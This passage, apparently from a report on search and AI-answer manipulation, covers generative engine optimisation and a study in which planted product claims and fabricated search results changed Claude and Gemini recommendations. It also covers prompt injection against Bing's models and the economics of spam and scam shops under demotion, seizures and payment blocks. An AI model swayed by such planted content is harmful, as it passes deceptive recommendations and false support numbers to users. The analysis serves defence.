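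The size of the reduction makes this a practical concern. A page chosen at random from ten has a 50 percent chance of being among the five that the model reads, so an ordinary page's success rate may be close to 50 percent, though the main results do not include the rate for the same pages before rewriting. Against that baseline, a rate of 6 percent would be a heavy penalty for having been optimised, whereas a neutral defence would only cancel the advantage.

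Truth is a better test than intent, but it does not settle every case. Nestaas and colleagues give the example of a shop that describes its phones as the best and cheapest because people search for those words. Matching a page to what people search for is ordinary, accepted SEO. Human shoppers have learned to discount such boasts, but models tend to favour text that closely matches the question, even when the claim is baseless.

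A true statement can be part of a deception. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, tested product descriptions that truthfully said the item did not contain a certain substance. The substance was imaginary, and fabricated search results linked it to serious harm. An AI agent that looked it up could then mark down every rival product without the note. In simulated searches, this changed the recommendations of Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro for most of the four kinds of listing tested, which included supplements and jobs. GPT-5.4 and the Grok models mostly resisted it. Davidson and colleagues attribute the difference partly to training that gives retrieved text less weight than the user's words, so separating instructions from data may offer some protection against false claims too. The description broke no rule against false advertising, and a reviewer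 who looked at it alone would have approved it, because the false claims were on other pages.

Text that only a model can see, invented experts, and networks of sites falsely presented as independent are easy to classify. Honest pages don't need them, so products can penalise them without harming good writers. Added evidence is harder to judge from the page alone. In the original GEO study, one rewrite added a "staggering 70%" rise in the use of robots, with no source in the sentence, and the model gave the text more visibility without checking the figure. A reader can't tell whether such a figure is a helpful detail or an invention.

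Converting every retrieved page into the same plain prose before the model compares them might be fairer than demoting pages for their style. Fluently written pages would lose their advantage without being penalized. The converted pages would keep their statistics and quotations, however, and someone would still have to check whether those were real.

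## Penalties, seizures and blocked payments

A spammer who loses a page to a filter can usually make another. Defenders can also act against the business behind the pages by penalising whole sites, seizing domain names or stopping card payments. Two studies led by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, measured how these actions affected sellers of drugs, pirated software and fake luxury goods.

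### When spam pays

Over any period, a spam business makes money if

V × m > C + S + n × R

V is the number of visits the spammer can expect, and m is the average income per visit. The costs are C for content, S for sites and their promotion, and R for replacing a site after each removal, where n is the expected number of removals.

Suppose a shop sells fake hearing aids through search results. The figures here are invented. The shop gets 3,000 visits a month, one visitor in 150 buys, and each sale brings in $60 after the cost of the goods. That makes 20 sales and $1,200 a month, or 40 cents a visit. The seller spends $100 on text, $300 on sites and promotion, and $50 to replace the one site that defenders remove each month.

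| Change | Monthly income | Monthly cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,200 | $450 | $750 profit |
| A language model writes the text for nothing | $1,200 | $350 | $850 profit |
| Defenders remove four sites a month | $1,200 | $600 | $600 profit |
| A demotion takes away three-quarters of the visits | $300 | $450 | $150 loss |
| Two buyers in three cannot pay | $400 | $450 | $50 loss |

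Removing sites does little here because a replacement is cheap. Demotion and blocked payments affect all of the seller's income, but they have to be severe to make the business unprofitable. This seller breaks even at 1,125 visits a month (450/0.40) and would still make a profit after losing half the visits. The example doesn't include sales lost while the seller moves to a new site. If moving took long enough, those losses could make removals more effective.

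### Three banks behind most of the spam

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They studied spam email, which advertised many of the same goods as search spam. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam messages, visited the sites, and worked out which affiliate programme ran each shop. These programmes also handle payments and delivery, and typically pay spammers 30 to 50 percent of each sale they bring in.

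The researchers then placed more than 100 orders and obtained payment records for 76 of them. Only 13 banks received the money on the sellers' behalf, and three of those served the programmes behind more than 95 percent of the spam.

| What the seller needs | How concentrated it was | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar had almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 each in bulk, with about 900 registrars to choose from |
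| Web hosting | One provider had just over 10% of the web servers | From about $30 a month, with thousands of providers |
| Bank that accepts card payments | Three banks covered over 95% | Set-up fees and a wait of days or weeks |

A seller who loses a bank has to satisfy a new one, along with a payment processor and the card network. The researchers found no provider that would open an account in less than five days, and providers withheld part of a seller's money in case of problems. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months and found that many programmes had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

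Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain kinds of online card payment to the banks that served spammers. A few test purchases could keep the list of those banks up to date faster than sellers could find new ones. American card issuers had already blocked some payments for online gambling. But honest shops that sold the same kinds of goods through a listed bank would also lose their American customers. The 95 percent figure is also based on how much spam each programme sent, which may differ from its share of sales.

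Brand owners adopted a narrower version. They buy something from a counterfeit shop, trace the account that takes the payment, and complain to Visa or Mastercard, according to USENIX's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a summary of a conference talk. The International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition (IACC), which represents brand owners, runs an ongoing programme of this kind. IACC's *RogueBlock® Initiative* (2023) credits the programme with reducing counterfeiters' profits worldwide, but the document promotes the coalition's own service.

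Sellers responded by hiring intermediaries who offered "bullet-proof" card processing. USENIX describes these services as essential to keeping the sellers profitable, which suggests that the complaints hurt them. Sellers can also try to screen out test buyers by asking for identity documents, but that would put off real customers too.

### Counterfeit shops after demotion and seizure

*Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) studied sellers who depended on search. Three of the researchers had also written the 2011 cloaking study, and the team used an updated version of its detector, Dagger. From November 2013 to July 2014 they searched Google every day for 1,600 terms covering 16 luxury brands and product types, and checked the top 100 results for each. They found 2.7 million cloaked results, which led through 27,000 "doorway" sites to 7,484 shops. For the five worst-affected brands,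 31 to 42 percent of the top 100 results were cloaked at the peak.

The researchers estimated sales from order numbers. Each shop numbered its orders in sequence, so if two test orders a week apart received the numbers 500 and 570, other people had started 69 orders in between. Shops assigned a number before the customer paid, so the method overstates sales, but it shows when they rise or fall.

One counterfeit Chanel shop had left its visitor statistics open to the public. It received 93,509 visits in July and August 2014 and about one order for every 151. Wang and colleagues report that a fake handbag priced at $250 can cost as little as $20 to make. If every order was for one such bag, the shop earned about $1.50 per visit before shipping and fees, so a new domain name would pay for itself within a few visits.

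Demotion seemed to work when it was thorough. The campaign with the most doorways lost most of its places in Google's results in mid-December 2013, and its orders soon slowed. When the researchers tried to buy from its shops, they found that the shops had stopped processing orders. Google may have caused the decline by demoting the doorways, but the campaign's operators may also have stopped promoting them. Another campaign had almost no results in the top ten for most of March 2014, but it had hundreds in the top 100, and its orders held steady. People looking for cheap copies may be willing to read further down the results than most users, so a small drop in rank would not stop sales.

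Google's warning labels for hacked sites had little effect. They appeared on only 2.5 percent of the cloaked results. Google usually labelled only a site's home page, but the hackers had often altered pages deeper in the site. Where the researchers could measure the delay, the labels took 13 to 32 days on average to appear, and the campaign could keep making sales during that time.

Domain seizures were numerous but slow. Two firms acting for brand owners had seized almost 40,000 domains through American courts in about two years. During the study, however, they seized only 290, or 3.9 percent, of the shops the researchers had found. For 187 of these, the seller redirected the doorways to a new shop, on average 7 days after a seizure by one firm and 15 days after a seizure by the other.

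A rough calculation shows how much selling time a seizure cost. Shops seized by the first firm had been active for about 63 days on average (the midpoint of the researchers' range), and those seized by the second for about 52 days. If a seller had only one shop and replaced it each time, the share of time without a shop would be

7/(63 + 7) = 10%

15/(52 + 15) ≈ 22%

Many sellers lost less than this because they ran dozens of shops for several brands. One seller replaced a seized shop within 24 hours. The operators of the Chanel shop had moved to a new domain before brand owners seized the old one. Serving the legal papers for a seizure can cost 50 to 100 times as much as a new domain, so brand owners spread the cost by seizing hundreds or thousands of domains at a time. Waiting to seize them in bulk gave sellers longer to trade.

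The researchers bought from 16 of the shops, and just three banks processed the payments. The sample is small, but it suggests that sellers who relied on search also depended on a few banks. Wang and colleagues recommend acting against whole campaigns instead of single sites. Their software used patterns in the pages' code to assign each page to one of 52 campaigns, with 86.8 percent accuracy on labelled pages. An AI company could use the same approach to block related scam shops together, although honest shops that bought the same template would need a way to appeal.

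### Google extends its spam rules to AI answers

On May 15, 2026, Google changed the opening of its spam policies. According to Schwartz, in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the old text defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems "into ranking content highly". The new text also covers attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses in Google Search. Google said it wanted to make clear that the policies apply to all of Search (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google*, 2026). Ticong (2026), in *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, reports that Google described the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced. The change followed the BBC investigation in which Thomas Germain got AI tools to describe him as a hot-dog champion.

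Google enforces the policies with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers. A reviewer can impose a "manual action", which lowers a site in the results or removes it. If an owner keeps evading the rules, for example by moving the same material to a new subdomain, Google may remove more of the site. The policies do not set out a separate penalty for AI answers. AI Overviews cannot draw on a page that Google has removed from its index, but they may still draw on a demoted page. According to a January 2025 headline in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Spam*, Google could show sites under manual actions in AI Overviews.

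Most of what is known about the effect concerns lists in which a company ranks its own product first. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, the search consultant Lily Ray (2026) describes checking AI Overviews for 100 queries for the "best" business product of some type on three dates between April and June 2026. By her count, citations of self-ranking lists in AI Overviews fell by 38 percent, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. When an answer did cite such a list, it left the list's publisher out of its recommendations 83 percent of the time. Some companies may therefore have written pages that helped their rivals.

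The 83 percent figure is weak evidence of a penalty. If a list named ten products and an answer recommended three of them at random, each product would have a 70 percent chance of being left out. The model may also give less weight to a company's praise of itself, or retrieve other pages that recommend its rivals. Ray's checks began before the clarification. She also has a commercial interest in the subject, because she works with companies that Google has penalised.

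Evidence from ordinary search results is mixed. Search Engine Land reported Ray's finding that several software companies lost 30 to 50 percent of their search visibility within weeks in early 2026, mostly in sections of their sites with dozens or hundreds of self-promotional lists. Google had not confirmed any change. Growth Memo's *Has Google demoted listicles* tracked 2,400 queries and 24,000 results from January onwards and found that the share of top-three positions held by lists of all kinds fell by 3.9 to 6.0 percentage points. But traffic to companies' own lists rose by a median of 38 percent, according to PPC Land's *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (2026). Both findings could be true if Google demoted the companies with the most lists and the remaining lists gained some of their visitors.

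According to Rijo, Google has also run four spam updates in 2026, and the interval between them has shrunk to 37 days. Montti (2026) says in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* that the August update reportedly targeted mass-produced AI text. More frequent updates should shorten the time a new tactic has to recover its costs. However, nobody has separated the effect of the May wording from the effects of these updates or of the changes that began in January.

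Google's penalties do not directly bind other AI companies. Ray expected the losses in Google's results to spread to products that draw on those results, probably including ChatGPT. But Growth Memo cites data from Peec, which tracks AI answers, showing no apparent demotion of self-promotional lists in the citations of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot or Google's own AI products. In its guidelines for site owners, Microsoft similarly forbids one tactic, prompt injection against the language models Bing uses, and threatens to demote or remove offending sites. OpenAI or Perplexity can protect users by excluding a site without announcing it, but a penalty deters other spammers only if site owners know about it.

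### Rented reputation and the dispute in Europe

Google's most disputed rule concerns pages that one company publishes on another's site. Google generally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain. A casino promoter can exploit this by paying a respected medical site to host a page of casino reviews, which then ranks higher than it would on the promoter's own site. Marketers call this "parasite SEO". It achieves much the same as buying an expired domain, except that the host is still in business and shares the income.

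Google announced a policy against the practice in March 2024 and began imposing manual actions that May. The policy exempts news agency copy, opinion columns, forums and comment sections, so it doesn't cover planted Reddit posts. Reviewers consider whether the material matches the host's design and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether copies appear elsewhere. In one of Google's examples, a business magazine hosts an unsigned article about CBD oil that duplicates a seller's text and that readers cannot reach from the magazine's menus. Google would probably act against that page but accept a coupon section that the publisher edits, labels as commercial and links from its home page.

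Publishers object that the policy threatens a legitimate source of income. Many newspapers run coupon or product review sections with commercial partners, and the money helps pay for journalism. A manual action can cut off visitors to a section even if readers find the section useful. Publishers also depend on Google for much of their audience, so Google, which has its own advertising business, is deciding which of their commercial arrangements may succeed. ActMeraki, a German media company, complained to the European Commission about the policy in 2025.

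The Commission opened an investigation in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest online platforms to be fair and non-discriminatory towards businesses that depend on them. A company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission was concerned that the policy penalised a common way for publishers to earn money from their sites.

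Google called the investigation misguided. It argued that users had complained about poor pages on well-known sites, and that without the policy anyone could pay for a good ranking and push down smaller sites that had earned theirs. It also pointed out that a German court had rejected a similar claim. Google's point about smaller sites is strong, because without the policy a lender that publishes honest terms on its own site would have to compete with pages that rank well on a university's reputation.

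In August 2026 Google decided to stop these manual actions in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It still imposes them on results shown elsewhere.

| | Users outside the EEA | Users in the EEA |
|---|---|---|
| What Google may do | Impose a manual action on the pages | Rank the pages separately from the rest of the site |
| What the pages lose | Some or all of their visibility | Over time, the advantage of the host's reputation |
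| How owners can object | Reconsideration request, and mediation if eligible | Faster reconsideration with fuller reasons, and outside dispute resolution |

The European version answers the publishers' main complaint, because a good coupon section can still rank on its merits, and it addresses Google's stated concern about borrowed rankings. But it deters much less. Google says that a section it separates does not lose the main site's ranking signals immediately, and that its systems learn to rank the section independently over time. Someone who rents space on a respected site can therefore profit from the host's reputation until Google notices and for a while afterwards, then keep whatever visitors the page attracts by itself. In the cost condition, V falls slowly and the owner doesn't have to pay for a replacement.

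Separate ranking also leaves the host's name on the page. If an AI answer cites a newspaper for a casino recommendation, readers may trust the newspaper regardless of how Google ranked the section. The advertisements in *Time*'s copies for AI systems pose the same problem. Because Google treats the same pages differently inside and outside the EEA, researchers could now measure the effect of the penalties by running identical searches in both places.

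### Scam shops and fake support numbers

The cost condition favours scam shops more than sellers of counterfeits, because a shop that sends nothing keeps almost the whole payment. In another invented example, one visitor in 150 places an $80 order. Each visit is worth about 53 cents, so a $12 domain pays for itself after 23 visits. A language model can write the product descriptions for almost nothing. Removing the shop after a week would do little to discourage its owner.

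People who reach a scam shop through an AI answer may also be more likely to buy than those who come from search results, because most answers that included a risky shop in Podqi's test recommended it. Podqi's and Netcraft's results show that fraudsters can get into AI answers, but neither company measured how many people clicked or lost money.

Scam shops that take cards need a bank or a payment intermediary, so complaints to card networks should work against them as they did against counterfeiters. An AI company that finds a scam shop in its answers could block the shop and report its address to the card networks. A test purchase would then identify the account that receives the payments, which may serve many other shops. Closing that account would harm the fraudster much more than the loss of one domain.

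A fraudster who impersonates customer support may not need a shop or even a visit to a website. If an AI answer repeats a false telephone number for an airline, the user can call it, and the fraudster can ask for a bank transfer or gift cards. Complaints about a card account do not stop these payments. One successful call may bring in hundreds of dollars, so a page that deceives only a few people can be profitable. To stop these scams, defenders have to keep the number out of the answer, because they have little time to act afterwards.

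Google says its automated systems try to keep scams out of search results, including fake customer support sites and false contact details. In May 2025, Search Engine Roundtable reported in a headline that better AI was helping Google stop 20 times as many scam pages. That figure covers only the pages Google caught, and the number it missed could also have grown.

AI products could apply a stricter rule to telephone numbers than to most facts, giving a company's support number only if it appears on the company's own website. This would sometimes withhold a correct number for a small business that has only a directory entry. The product could link to the directory instead, and that inconvenience seems minor compared with connecting a caller to a thief. The product would still need to identify the company's real website, and products sometimes fail at this, as in Netcraft's example of an AI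 answer that linked to a fake Wells Fargo login page.

### Propaganda does not need sales

State propaganda does not have to make money, because a government pays for it to gain influence. Blocking card payments would remove little or nothing that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network depends on. Demotion can still shrink the network's audience, but its sites can stay online without visitors for as long as the sponsor keeps paying.

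That willingness may depend on what the sponsor hears about results. A contractor such as the Social Design Agency has a reason to report success, and chatbot citations of its sites are easy to count and show to the sponsor. Audits that report alarming figures without separating answers that repeat a false claim from answers that rebut it could help contractors claim success. Publishing the questions and full answers would make exaggeration harder, but it would also show the contractor which questions produced a citation.

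Sanctions can still make hosting companies and registrars unwilling to serve a known propaganda contractor, and a hosting company did block at least three of the agency's reference sites. But domains and machine translation are cheap enough that a government can easily replace what it loses. Sanctions probably matter more when they reach people and organisations that are hard to replace, such as experienced managers or a media outlet that readers already trust.
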